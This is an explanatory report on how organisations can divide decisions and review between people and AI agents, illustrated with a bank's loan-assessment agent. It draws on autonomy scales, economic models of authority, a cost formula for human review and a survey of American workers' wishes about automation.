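# How much control people should keep over AI-assisted work: what is acceptable and what is technically possible

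## What is the difference between acceptable and technically possible control?

Human control over AI-assisted work is the share of deciding, checking and approving that people keep when an AI system does some or all of a job. Engineers have argued for decades about how to divide work between operators and machines in aircraft, control rooms and cars. The same question now arises in office work because of AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks of several steps using software tools. An agent can read a folder of documents, work out what matters in them, draft a conclusion and send it without a person taking part in any step, but whether a person should take part is a separate question.

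*Technically necessary involvement* is the least human involvement with which current AI can do a task to the required standard. It changes as the technology does, but it is not purely technical, because somebody has to set the standard. A bank that tolerates one bad loan in fifty needs less human involvement than a bank that tolerates one in five hundred, even if both run the same software. *Acceptable control* is the amount of human control that the law permits and that the people affected and the organisation accountable for the work will accept. It depends on people and institutions, can differ from one party to the next, and does not necessarily fall when AI improves.

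Suppose a bank has an AI agent that can assess loan applications alone. It reads the application and bank statements, checks the credit history, estimates the risk that the applicant will not repay, and writes a recommendation with reasons. Almost no human involvement is technically necessary. How much control is acceptable is harder to say, because at least four parties have a stake in it. The credit analyst who used to assess applications could lose a job and a skill, and may still have to sign the file. The bank bears the losses on bad loans and pays anyone who reviews the agent's work. The applicant wants a correct answer, but may also want an explanation and a person who can change the outcome. The regulator needs to find out how the bank lends and hold somebody accountable for it. These parties could easily want different amounts of control, and there is no obvious way to combine their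 preferences.

Workers or customers may want more control over AI-assisted work than the task needs, or less. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) had American workers and AI experts rate the same occupational tasks. Financial examiners mostly wanted considerable collaboration with the AI on work that the experts thought needed none, while aerospace engineers mostly chose moderate collaboration for work in which the experts considered human involvement essential. Only ten people answered for each of these two occupations, so the examples illustrate both kinds of mismatch but don't measure how common they are.

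In the second kind of gap, a person may hand over a task before the AI does it well because the task is dull, the backlog is long, or the failures are hard to see. A lending manager in a hurry might let the agent approve small loans while it still misreads the income of self-employed applicants. Everyone in the office could be content with this, but that wouldn't make the loans any sounder. "Acceptable" therefore describes what people and institutions will go along with, and they can be wrong.

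### The parts of control

Control has several dimensions, although this report has so far treated it as a single quantity. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents at home and at work, and concluded that delegation has four dimensions. Execution is how much of the task the AI performs. Collaboration is how far the person stays involved, and leadership is how far the AI directs the activity. Authority concerns whether people can still approve, review or override consequential actions. It corresponds to what is elsewhere called decision authority, the right to make the final choice, including rejecting what the AI proposes.

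Wheeler and colleagues argue that these dimensions "need not move together". For example, one respondent wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to ask for approval before confirming any of them. The agent would do nearly all the work but have no final authority. The ratings also support the argument for collaboration. After accounting for trust and other factors, people who thought a task needed more collaboration did not want less of it automated. Leadership was less independent, since people who wanted the AI to lead also tended to want it to do more. The evidence on authority is thinner because respondents did not rate it. Wheeler and colleagues inferred it from written answers, and respondents explicitly kept a right to review, approve, choose or override in only 8.8% of them. This shows that some people separate doing a task from making the decisions, but not that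 most people do.

The bank could divide its lending work in many ways. The agent might do the entire assessment and an analyst make the decision, so the AI does most of the execution and the human has all the authority. Or an analyst might spend the afternoon answering the agent's questions about the applicant's trade, while the agent chooses what to look into next and the software issues the decision. The second analyst is far busier than the first but has much less say.

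Something like that second arrangement already exists. Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues (2022), in *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI*, drew on a large survey of German workers whose software or production machines gave them instructions. In much of the automation they found, the system made the decisions and the workers carried them out. Not all of these systems used AI, but they show that machines do not always take over labour before judgement, and that a worker can be indispensable to a task and have hardly any control over it.

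Employers gave the work and the decisions based on it to different people long before AI agents existed. Shao and colleagues built their survey on the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupational tasks. It lists analysing credit data to determine the risk of a loan under credit analysts, and approving or rejecting loans under financial managers. An agent can therefore take over the analysis without also taking over the decision to approve the loan.

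*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) draws finer distinctions, separating the authority to perform a task from the authority to break it into parts, to start it, and to change the terms of the collaboration. For example, someone who can change the rule about which loans need a human signature has more control over lending than anyone who signs.

### The Human Agency Scale

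Shao and colleagues devised the Human Agency Scale (HAS) for their survey to rank tasks by how much human involvement they require. The loan examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from the survey.

| Level | Human involvement | What it could look like in lending |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | None: the agent handles the task by itself | The agent assesses the application and no analyst takes part |
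| H2 | Minimal input, which brings the agent to its best performance | An analyst clears up an illegible payslip |
| H3 | An equal partnership that does better than either side alone | The agent works through the accounts, the analyst interviews the applicant, and they combine what they find |
| H4 | Human input that the agent needs to complete the task | The agent prepares the figures but cannot reach a sound assessment without the analyst's view of the business |
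| H5 | Continuous involvement, without which the agent cannot function | The analyst makes the assessment and directs the agent at every step |

Shao and colleagues stress that a higher level is not better than a lower one. They suggest fully automating tasks at H1 and H2, and using tools to support a human worker on tasks at H3 and above.

The scale is useful as a common vocabulary, but it only roughly fits the two terms defined earlier. H2 and H3 describe the human involvement that gives the best result, while H4 and H5 describe the involvement the agent needs to avoid failing. A loan assessment could belong at H3 because an analyst and agent together do better than either alone, even if no human involvement is technically necessary because the agent alone meets the bank's standard.

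The workers' ratings are also hard to interpret. Shao and colleagues treat them as the level of involvement workers want, but they asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker could answer that honestly without revealing how much control he or she wants. The ratings probably mix wishes with technical guesses, and no one can separate the two afterwards.

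### Scales that start from the machine

On the older scales, the level rises with the machine's share of the work. According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), these scales go back to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) developed it into a general framework in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025) set out its levels in the textbook chapter *Automation*. At level 1 the computer offers no assistance. It offers all the options at level 2, a narrowed selection at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. From level 7 upwards it acts on its own, and the levels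 differ only in how much it tells the person, until at level 10 it ignores the person.

The framework also separates four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each can have its own level. The bank's agent might collect bank statements without human involvement but only suggest a decision.

Shao and colleagues present their scale, the HAS, as a human-centred complement to this "AI-first" tradition. The contrast is real, but part of it is only a matter of which end of the scale is numbered 1. More importantly, the HAS describes what the person contributes to the work, while the ten levels mostly describe who chooses and who can stop the choice. This makes the ten levels better for describing decision authority. For example, at level 5 no loan goes out until the analyst approves it, while at level 6 the loan goes out at five o'clock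 unless the analyst objects. An analyst who is off sick therefore blocks every loan at level 5 and none at level 6. The HAS could rate both arrangements the same because the agent does the same work in each.

The best-known scale of this kind is for cars. In the chart of driving automation levels from SAE International (2021), the engineering standards body, the driver must supervise constantly at levels 0 to 2 and must take over when the feature requests it at level 3. At levels 4 and 5, the feature will not require the driver to take over, but only a level 5 feature can drive under all conditions. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) presents the levels as descriptive, not normative, so the existence of a level 4 car does not show that people ought to give up the driver's role.

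Some newer scales for AI agents start from the person's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) names its five levels after the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The operator directs everything and the observer can only watch. The paper lists as an open question how to prevent "user disengagement and meaningless approvals" at the approver level. This matters because an analyst who approves every loan unread has no real control over the decisions.

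Hornbæk and colleagues describe a popular strategy, maximum automation, in which designers give the machine every task it can do. People are left with the tasks that designers found too hard or too expensive to automate. In this report's terms, the designers let technically necessary involvement determine the human role without asking how much control is acceptable. Hornbæk and colleagues call the resulting risk that people lose final control the authority problem. They also find it in strategies that assign each task to whichever of the person or machine does it better, or that divide tasks between them at the lowest cost.

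### What AI can do in late 2026

Technically necessary human involvement is falling quickly for at least some kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a human professional 11.5 hours. Human graders compare each AI submission with a professional's version and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and 16.1% by July 2026, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Part of the gain came from a change in the test set-up, which by July included a second agent that inspected the work as a fussy client would and sent it back for correction. The July figure probably understates what agents can do now, since the leader then was Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude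 Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor with improvements in coding, reasoning and vision.

A test by the research group Epoch AI had more sobering results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how staff took tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the models' work by the standards they expect of human work. In the October round, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the grading criteria. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task in the November round. The two tests are compatible because work can meet most of an employer's criteria and still fall short of what the employer would accept from a colleague, while a client buying a single project may be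 easier to satisfy.

Neither result bears directly on who should decide, because neither test compared giving the AI the final say with giving it to a person. In both tests, people set the task and the standard, then accepted or refused the work. The Remote Labor Index also builds human authority into its definition of success, since a project counts only if a reasonable client would accept it. Even if an AI scored 100%, leaving the client no cause to refuse its work, the client would still have the right to refuse it.

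## Why does better AI performance not settle who should decide?

A client who can refuse an AI's work, however good it is, has what economists call formal authority. Economists studied who should hold this authority long before AI agents existed, mostly by asking when a boss should let a subordinate decide. The answer depends on which of them is better at the job, but also on how hard each works when the other has the last word and how far their aims agree.

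### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. Someone can have the first without the second because deciding well takes information. In the paper's model, a superior and a subordinate choose among several projects, some of them very bad, and at first neither knows which is which. Each can make an effort to find out. If the superior learns what the projects are worth, she picks the one she likes best, whatever the subordinate proposes. Otherwise she accepts his proposal, because his favourite is probably worth something to her and a blind choice could be much worse. He then has real authority, although she could overrule him at any time.

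The bank's lending agent can end up in the subordinate's position. Suppose a lending manager has to sign every loan but has time to investigate only one file in five. The agent always has a recommendation, so in effect it decides the other four. The paperwork wouldn't show this, because the manager's signature is on every loan.

Overload of this kind is an old problem in human hierarchies, and Aghion and Tirole list urgency as another reason that real authority shifts to subordinates. An AI can also gain real authority through the choices it offers. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to argue that this can happen when a system proposes the options and frames the trade-offs, even if managers keep formal sign-off. A manager who reads every file carefully may still see only the three sets of loan terms that the agent listed.

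Losing control has benefits too. A subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him has little reason to investigate, so a superior who interferes less gets more initiative from him. She gets more still if she gives up the formal right to decide, but she sometimes ends up with a project that suits him better than it suits her. Aghion and Tirole also describe a middle course, in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can stop the project later, at some loss. She then steps in only when the project would do more damage than stopping it. Similarly, a bank that let its agent pay out loans and checked them afterwards would correct only the large mistakes, because recalling money is expensive.

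### Why a more accurate AI can weaken human effort

An AI agent needs no encouragement to investigate, so only the person working beside it has to be motivated. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the earlier model to this case. The AI finds the organisation's best option with probability E, at no extra cost. The person finds their own best option with a probability that rises with effort. The organisation gives one of them the final say, and whichever has it accepts the other's recommendation if its own search finds nothing.

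When the AI has the final say, the person's work matters only if the AI has found nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E. If the person gains b from getting their favourite option, the expected reward for finding it is (1 − E)b. When the person has the final say, the reward is (1 − Eβ)b, where β is the share of b that the AI's choice would have given them anyway. Since β is at most 1, people work at least as hard when they have authority. But the reward shrinks as E rises under either arrangement, and Athey and colleagues describe the person as tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel".

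The organisation can lose more from this than it gains from the AI. In a simple version of the model, a person without an AI always finds an answer, but when the AI has the final say, the person's success rate is 1 − E, where E is the AI's success rate. Suppose the person's favourite option is worth 80% as much to the organisation as the ideal one. Without an AI, the organisation gets 80% of the ideal value. An AI that succeeds half the time contributes 50%, and the person, who now also succeeds half the time, adds 20% when the AI fails, for a total of 70%. The AI has to succeed 75% of the time for the organisation to do as well as it did without one. The example overstates how well people do alone, since few find the right answer every time, but it shows how improving one part of a team can make the whole team worse.

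Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation might deliberately use a less reliable AI than it could build, or one whose choices the person dislikes enough to make an effort to avoid. A bank would probably struggle to justify to its regulator that it had made its software worse to keep analysts attentive. The model reaches this conclusion because it considers only authority and the quality of the AI, whereas a real employer can also reward careful work. Athey told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does part of their jobs. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) proposes a bonus for decisions that people make independently. Without one, a person may sensibly accept the AI's answer even when their own would be more accurate, because the gain is not worth the effort.

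Checking an AI's work creates a similar conflict. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task alone, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. The benefit of checking is proportional to the AI's error rate but the effort is not, so the worker checks less as the AI improves. The worker also considers only their own losses, and in the paper's main numerical example the institution loses twice as much from a failure as the worker does. A worker can therefore hand over too much work and check too little of it without being lazy or misinformed. In the model it is best to hand over either everything or nothing, so a slight improvement in the AI can make a worker switch from one to the other.

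In the model by Athey and colleagues, the AI should always decide if its success rate E is at least as high as the share of the ideal value that the organisation gets from the person's favourite option (80% in the example). But success here means finding the option that the organisation would most want, all things considered, and an AI could forecast every loan default correctly without being able to do that.

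### Prediction and judgement

*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) separates two parts of a decision, prediction and judgement. Prediction uses available information to produce missing information, such as the chance that an applicant will default. Judgement is working out what each possible outcome is worth. A later chapter, *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019), gives the example of card fraud. A bank refuses a payment it knows is fraudulent, but when it is unsure, it has to know how bad it is to refuse an honest customer compared with paying a thief, and a fraud forecast does not contain that information.

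Lending works the same way. Suppose, again for illustration, that a bank earns €400 on a repaid loan and loses €9,600 on a default. It should lend when the chance of default is below 4%. If the bank also thinks that turning away a customer who would have repaid costs it €200 in goodwill, the limit rises to about 5.9%. An applicant with a 5% chance of default therefore gets the loan only if the bank counts the lost goodwill. A more accurate forecast of default would not help the bank decide whether to count it.

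Better prediction changes which kind of judgement is useful. In the 2018 model, a decision-maker with poor predictions chooses the safe option, so judgement helps only when it uncovers a hidden reason to take a risk. With good predictions, the decision-maker takes more risks, and judgement helps when it uncovers a hidden reason not to. As the bank's agent improves, an analyst who is good at spotting promising applicants therefore becomes less valuable, and one who is good at spotting problems becomes more valuable.

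Agrawal and colleagues also explain why people give up decisions that they would have made better than the machine. They assume that people's judgement gets worse as they apply it to more kinds of case. If so, people do better overall by concentrating on the cases where judgement matters most and using the machine's prediction for the rest, including some that human attention would have improved. This is a good argument against insisting on human judgement everywhere. If a bank makes its analysts think hard about every small loan, they may judge the large ones less well.

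The division between prediction and judgement is less secure now than when these papers appeared. Agrawal and colleagues assumed in the 2019 chapter that only humans can judge. But the 2018 paper already acknowledged that whenever a person overrules a machine, its developers gain a training example, and that with enough examples the machine can predict the person's judgement. The likely obstacles it named were rare events, people keeping their data private, and workers with reason to sabotage the training of their own replacements. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, go further and argue that AI agents are increasingly taking over the judgement that earlier models reserved for people. They see people's capacity to check what agents have done as the scarce resource, because the cost of automating work keeps falling while checking still takes human time. They also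 warn that automating junior work removes the practice people need to become good at checking.

The paper is theoretical, and its claims about pace are forecasts, but the direction it predicts is plausible. An agent that can turn a vague request into a day's finished work must already guess fairly well what its user values. But an agent that perfectly predicts the lending manager's judgement has learned only how bad the manager thinks a wrongful refusal is. The applicant may think it is far worse. More data cannot settle whose judgement should count, so someone needs the right to decide.

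### What one review is worth

Day to day, organisations face a narrower choice than who should hold authority over lending. They have an AI's output and must decide whether to pay a person to look at it. The net value of reviewing one case is the expected saving from errors that the reviewer corrects, minus the expected cost of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils, minus the cost of the review:

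V = p·c·L − (1 − p)·f·M − k

All the loan figures in the table and in the calculations that follow are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| p | The AI's error rate | 5% or 1% |
| c | Share of errors that the reviewer corrects | 60% |
| L | Cost of an error | €2,000 |
| f | Share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils | 2% |
| M | Cost of spoiling a correct output | €500 |
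| k | Cost of the review | €20 |

The output is wrong with probability p, and the reviewer then corrects it with probability c, so a review avoids the loss L with probability p·c. The output is right with probability 1 − p, and the reviewer then spoils it with probability f. At an error rate of 5%, the review saves €60 in corrected errors, loses €9.50 in spoiled outputs and costs €20 to carry out, which leaves +€30.50. At an error rate of 1%, the saving drops to €12 and the other two items come to €29.90, which leaves −€17.90. Setting V to zero gives the break-even error rate:

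p = (k + f·M) / (c·L + f·M) = 30 / 1,210, or about 2.5%

If a review exists only to catch errors, better AI performance can settle who should decide. A bank whose agent's error rate falls from 5% to 1% should stop reviewing ordinary loans, and would waste money by keeping an analyst on them out of caution.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads financial documents. Review pays when the chance that the software is right is below 1 − r − k/L, where r is the chance that an item is still wrong after review. This is the same condition as V > 0 if the errors that reviewers introduce cost as much as the errors they miss. No single confidence threshold therefore suits every decision. If an error on a large loan costs €20,000, a review is worth €90.10 even at an error rate of 1%. If an error costs less than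 about €33, a review costs more than it saves even when the AI is always wrong.

An average error rate can be misleading for a similar reason. Suppose the agent's overall error rate of 1% is made up of 6.4% for self-employed applicants, who are a tenth of the total, and 0.4% for everyone else. Reviewing all the loans still loses an average of €17.90 per loan. But reviewing a self-employed applicant's loan gains €47.44, while reviewing anyone else's loses €25.16, so the bank should review only the self-employed applicants' loans. The reviewer's overall record can also be misleading, because an analyst who is worse than the agent overall may still be better on the cases that are hard for the agent. According to *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), sending a group of cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the AI on that group.

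The other quantities can also change. *Queue & AI* (2026) points out that each review delays everything else in the reviewer's queue. If that delay costs the bank €15 per review, k rises to €35 and the break-even error rate rises from 2.5% to 3.7%.

The reviewer's effort may also fall as the AI improves, as the models of motivation predict. Suppose the agent's error rate drops from 5% to 3% and the analyst, who now rarely finds anything, corrects 30% of errors instead of 60%. The share of loans that go out with an uncorrected error then rises from 2% to 2.1%, and the expected cost of these errors rises from €40 to €42 a loan, although the bank still pays for the same reviews. How far real reviewers behave like this has to be tested in experiments.

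*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a rule of this kind on AI reviewers checking AI drafts. In the instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking every line took 27 minutes, so it saved time on average when the error rate was above 4.5%. In almost every review, the reviewer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked either everything or nothing, and it switched to checking everything close to the break-even point as the stated error rate rose. A human analyst might not follow the rule as closely, and usually nobody tells the analyst the error rate.

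### Valuing a human decision for its own sake

The formula so far gives a review value only if it changes the result. People may also value having a person decide, whatever the effect on accuracy. If they value this at v, the review is worth V + v. With v = €25, the value of reviewing a loan at an error rate of 1% rises from −€17.90 to +€7.10, and the break-even error rate falls from 2.5% to about 0.4%. If the agent were perfect, the review would still not be worth doing, because it would cost €30, counting the correct outputs that the analyst spoils, which is more than the €25 that people value it at.

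Economists have long accepted that a right to decide can be worth something to the person who holds it. Aghion and Tirole note that employers let employees choose their own clothes and hairstyles, which matter a great deal to the employee and usually little to the firm. In return, the employer can pay a lower wage or take back control of something else. An analyst who would accept lower pay to keep the final say over loans puts a price on v. Applicants make no such bargain with the bank, so their v is harder to observe. It can also be negative, since some would rather not have a stranger read their bank statements.

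We can easily overstate v by counting the risk of error twice. An applicant may want a human decision only because he expects the agent to misread his accounts, a risk the formula already includes through p and L. If the whole €25 reflects fear of errors, the true v is zero and the review is still worth −€17.90. The review is worthwhile only if the applicant would still value a human decision at €17.90 or more while believing that the formula has the error rate right. Surveys have begun to examine whether such preferences persist as AI performance improves.

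The opposite mistake is possible when L covers only the bank's losses, because the formula then omits the applicant's loss from a wrongful refusal, whoever would be liable for it. That loss belongs in L, not v, because it matters less as the agent makes fewer errors. Putting it in v would justify human review long after the errors had become too rare to be a reason for it.

Someone who values a human decision at €25 presumably wants a person to consider the case. If the analyst signs without reading, the bank gets no corrections, and the applicant gets a human decision in name only. The applicant may be content as long as he does not find out, but that is a poor reason to count the €25.

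A legal duty should not be included in v. If the law entitles applicants to a human decision, the bank may not weigh that right against a saving of €17.90 to justify breaking the law. The duty rules out skipping the review, and the bank has to choose the best remaining arrangement. Some firms do treat fines as a price, but being able to afford a fine does not make the conduct lawful. The formula still shows what the duty costs. On 10,000 loans a year at an error rate of 1%, the cost is €179,000 before counting any v, which legislators might want to know before they impose the duty.

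Dignity is harder to include in the calculation. Someone who believes that a machine should never decide whether a family loses its home is unlikely to name a sum that would change her mind. Setting v very high to reflect her view would justify any amount of review, and setting it to zero would ignore her view. An economist could reply that the reviews still cost money even if she refuses to name a price. If the bank spends €30 a loan on reviews that correct nothing, it has €30 less for lowering interest rates, and other applicants bear the loss.

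It is sensible to deal with such cases before doing any arithmetic. A bank or a legislature can set aside a few decisions that it will not hand over, such as repossessing a home, and accept any resulting loss. It can then use the formula for the rest. Even Aghion and Tirole, whose model trades decision rights against profit, say that contracts or the law should protect employees from having to carry out policies they find offensive, such as covering up a scandal. But the list of exceptions has to stay short. If the bank treats every loan decision as a matter of dignity, its analysts will have to review everything and will have little time for the cases that justified the exceptions.

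### Spending a limited review budget

Few organisations have enough reviewers to do every worthwhile review. If the bank knew the chance of error in each case, and each review took the same time, it could rank the cases by V + v and work down the list until time ran out. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* shows that such a policy has diminishing returns, since the most valuable reviews come first. For yes-or-no classifications, *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) gives the simpler rule of reviewing the cases in which the AI's estimated probability is closest to 50%. This rule maximises the number of correct answers if reviewers make no mistakes and the AI's probabilities are accurate. It is a bad rule when some mistakes cost far more than others, because it would put a doubtful small loan ahead of a fairly safe large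 one.

Both approaches depend on knowing how reliable the AI is, and a bank with a new agent does not know this. If it knows only the average error rate of 1%, it will review nothing and miss the €47.44 it could gain on each self-employed applicant. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes adjusting the AI's authority as evidence about its reliability builds up. But gathering this evidence also takes human time, and the bank has to decide where to spend it.

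*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) addresses this problem for a firm with many tasks, a cheap AI prediction for each case and a fixed budget for human answers. The firm uses the human answers to correct the AI's average result on each task and to learn how far it can rely on that result, not to approve or reject individual outputs. For the bank, a task could be estimating how often applicants of a certain type have misreported their income.

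If the firm knew how hard each task was, the best number of human checks on a task would be proportional to the square root of (importance × difficulty ÷ cost per check). Difficulty here means how much human answers still vary after the firm has made the best use of the AI's predictions. The formula uses a square root because each further check on a task reduces the uncertainty by less than the one before. Suppose the bank has 300 checks to divide between two types of loan that are equally important and cost the same to check, but one is four times as difficult as the other. It should assign 200 checks to the harder type and 100 to the easier.

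The firm does not know how difficult each task is, so in Ye and colleagues' method it learns this as it spends its budget. It first checks every task a few times, three in their experiments, and estimates each task's difficulty from the results. It then spends the next check on the task where it expects the largest reduction in error for the cost. When comparing tasks, the firm assumes that those with few checks are harder than they have looked so far, so that it does not neglect a task that seemed easy by luck. In the long run, every task keeps some share of the budget. The bank needs the same protection, because if its analysts checked only the loans that the agent had flagged as doubtful, they would never discover the mistakes that the agent makes with confidence.

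In simulations with 100 tasks, the method needed up to 22.7% fewer human answers to match the accuracy of an even split of the budget. When Ye and colleagues tested it on 68 real survey questions, for which an AI model had predicted individual respondents' answers, it saved at most 4.5%. The gains grew when they made the questions differ more in importance, cost or difficulty. With fewer than about 1,650 answers in total, or 24 per question, an even split was more accurate, because a few unrepresentative early answers could make a hard question look easy, so it got too few further checks. A bank that can afford only about twenty checks per type of loan would probably do better to spread them evenly across the types.

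## How much control do workers want to keep?

Workers have the most to lose if an AI agent takes over their tasks, so an employer that wants to know how much people value human decisions can start by asking its own. Shao and colleagues, who devised the Human Agency Scale (HAS), ran what is probably the most detailed survey of what workers want. Between January and May 2025, they collected ratings of 844 tasks from 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations, and 52 AI experts rated the same tasks. The resulting database, WORKBank, contains estimates of what workers want and what AI could do, although neither estimate is very precise.

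### The WORKBank survey

Shao and colleagues selected the tasks in the Department of Labor's catalogue that people do on a computer at least once a month. They recruited workers through Prolific (a site for paid research participants), Upwork (a freelance marketplace), LinkedIn and flyers. The workers did a short spoken interview about their jobs and then rated only tasks they had done themselves. Before giving a view on automating a task, they rated how much they enjoyed it and how much they would worry about being replaced if an AI could do it. Shao and colleagues wanted them to have both considerations in mind when they answered the study's two main questions.

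| What the question measures | Question | Answers, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Desire for automation | If an AI system can do the whole task, "how much do you want it to do it for you?" | Not at all, slightly, moderately, a lot, entirely |
| Human involvement (HAS) | If an AI system assists, "how much collaboration between you and the AI system would be needed" for effective completion? | None, limited, moderate, considerable, essential |

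The experts used the same scales to rate how much of each task current AI could do and how much human involvement it would need. Twenty-five of them were PhD students, and the rest were postdocs, professors and industry practitioners. At least two experts rated each task.

### What workers would hand over

For 46.1% of tasks, workers' average desire for automation was above 3, the midpoint of the scale, even though they had just thought about losing their jobs. But few tasks drew strong feelings either way, with 7.1% averaging 4 or more and 6.2% averaging 2 or less. Workers who gave a rating of at least 3 could tick their reasons. They chose freeing up time for more valuable work in 69.4% of cases, escaping repetition in 46.6%, and improving quality also in 46.6%.

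Many of the tasks that workers most wanted automated were clerical. Tax preparers rated scheduling appointments with clients 5.0 on average, the maximum, and payroll clerks rated recording corrections to past pay 4.6. Editors rated writing stories and articles only 1.6. But workers also wanted to keep some tasks that weren't creative. Travel clerks rated tracing lost baggage 1.5, and librarians rated cataloguing books 1.7.

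Resistance was greatest in arts, design and media, where only 17.1% of tasks scored above the midpoint. One art director wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious but ruled out using it to create content. Another art director would never use it to replace artists, and said it was bad at brainstorming anyway. Better AI could remove only the objection about brainstorming.

Shao and colleagues combined the workers' desire for automation with the experts' ratings of AI capability to sort the tasks into four zones.

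| Zone | Workers' desire | AI capability in early 2025 | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation "Green Light" | High | High | 43.1% |
| Automation "Red Light" | Low | High | 31.6% |
| R&D Opportunity | High | Low | 12.7% |
| Low Priority | Low | Low | 12.6% |

As AI improves, tasks that workers want automated move from the R&D Opportunity Zone to the Green Light Zone, but tasks they don't want automated also move from the Low Priority Zone to the Red Light Zone. Employers could therefore automate more tasks against their workers' wishes. If AI could do every task in the survey and workers' wishes stayed the same, the Green Light Zone would grow to 55.8% of tasks and the Red Light Zone to 44.2%.

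The boundary between high and low desire is somewhat arbitrary. The high-desire zones contain 55.8% of tasks, but only 46.1% of tasks scored above the midpoint, so the cut-off for the zones must be more generous. Many tasks lie close to the cut-off, and a slightly different one would move some tasks from the green-light zone to the red-light zone.

Workers' desire to have a task automated was only weakly correlated (0.17) with AI's ability to do it. Investors did not seem to follow workers' wishes. When Shao and colleagues matched start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks, 41.0% of the matches fell in the Red Light and Low Priority Zones, which they call a critical mismatch. But those zones contain 44.2% of the tasks, so the start-ups' focus seems unrelated to workers' wishes rather than opposed to them.

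### Where workers and experts disagree

On 47.5% of tasks, workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts considered necessary. Shao and colleagues report on the project's website that the gap was two levels on 16.4% of tasks. The two groups chose the same level on 26.9%, not far above the 20% expected from random choices. On the remaining 25.6%, workers chose a lower level than the experts did. Transportation planners, for example, mostly chose moderate collaboration where the experts considered considerable collaboration necessary. If the experts were right, these workers might hand over too much of their work to AI.

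Workers most often chose an equal partnership, the middle level of the scale, in 47 of the 104 occupations (45.2%). Stanford HAI's *What Workers Really Want from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary from the university institute where some of the researchers work, misreports this as 45.2% of respondents. An occupation can count towards the figure even if many of its workers chose another level. Editors were the only occupation in which workers mostly considered human involvement essential. The experts thought AI could already do most of the tasks alone in 16 occupations, including computer programmers and travel agents.

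Answers to the collaboration question reflect what workers believe about AI as well as how much control they want, so the 47.5% is not simply a demand for control. The questions just before it were about physical work, uncertainty, expertise and communication, which probably led people to think about the nature of the task rather than their own wishes. Those who chose moderate collaboration or more could then tick any of seven reasons, only one of which mentioned wanting to control a decision.

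The experts answered the same question, so much of the gap could come from disagreement about facts. For example, a payroll clerk may know how often the records are wrong, while an AI researcher may know how well an agent copes with bad records. Workers who fear for their jobs may also have exaggerated how much their tasks require a person, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that such fears may have kept some people from answering honestly.

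The question about automation is better evidence of what workers want because they are told to assume that the AI can do the whole task. A worker who still answers "not at all" should have some reason other than the AI's failures. But people may not set aside their doubts about AI when they answer.

### How reliable are the ratings?

The experts agreed with one another only moderately. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.54 for their ratings of capability and 0.51 for their ratings of how much human involvement is necessary. Other experts would probably have put some tasks in different zones. These experts also knew more about AI than about the jobs, so they could easily have missed difficulties that would be obvious to a tax preparer or a librarian.

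The workers' ratings have a larger problem, which Shao and colleagues report in an appendix. After they accounted for people's backgrounds and attitudes, only about 5% of the remaining variation in desire for automation came from differences between tasks. The other 95% came from differences between the answers of people rating the same task. At most about eight workers rated the average task, since the survey collected 7,016 ratings in all, and eight answers are too few to average out that much disagreement. The variance between tasks was 0.066 and the variance within them was 1.254, so the share of variation in the task averages that reflects real differences between tasks is roughly

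0.066 / (0.066 + 1.254/8) ≈ 0.30

Noise on this scale makes correlations look weaker than they are. Even if the experts' ratings contained no error, a true correlation of about 0.31 between desire and capability would show up as roughly 0.17. What AI can do may therefore matter more to workers than the headline figure suggests, though the link would still be modest. The task rankings are also fragile, because one or two different respondents could have moved the tax preparers' appointments from the top of the list.

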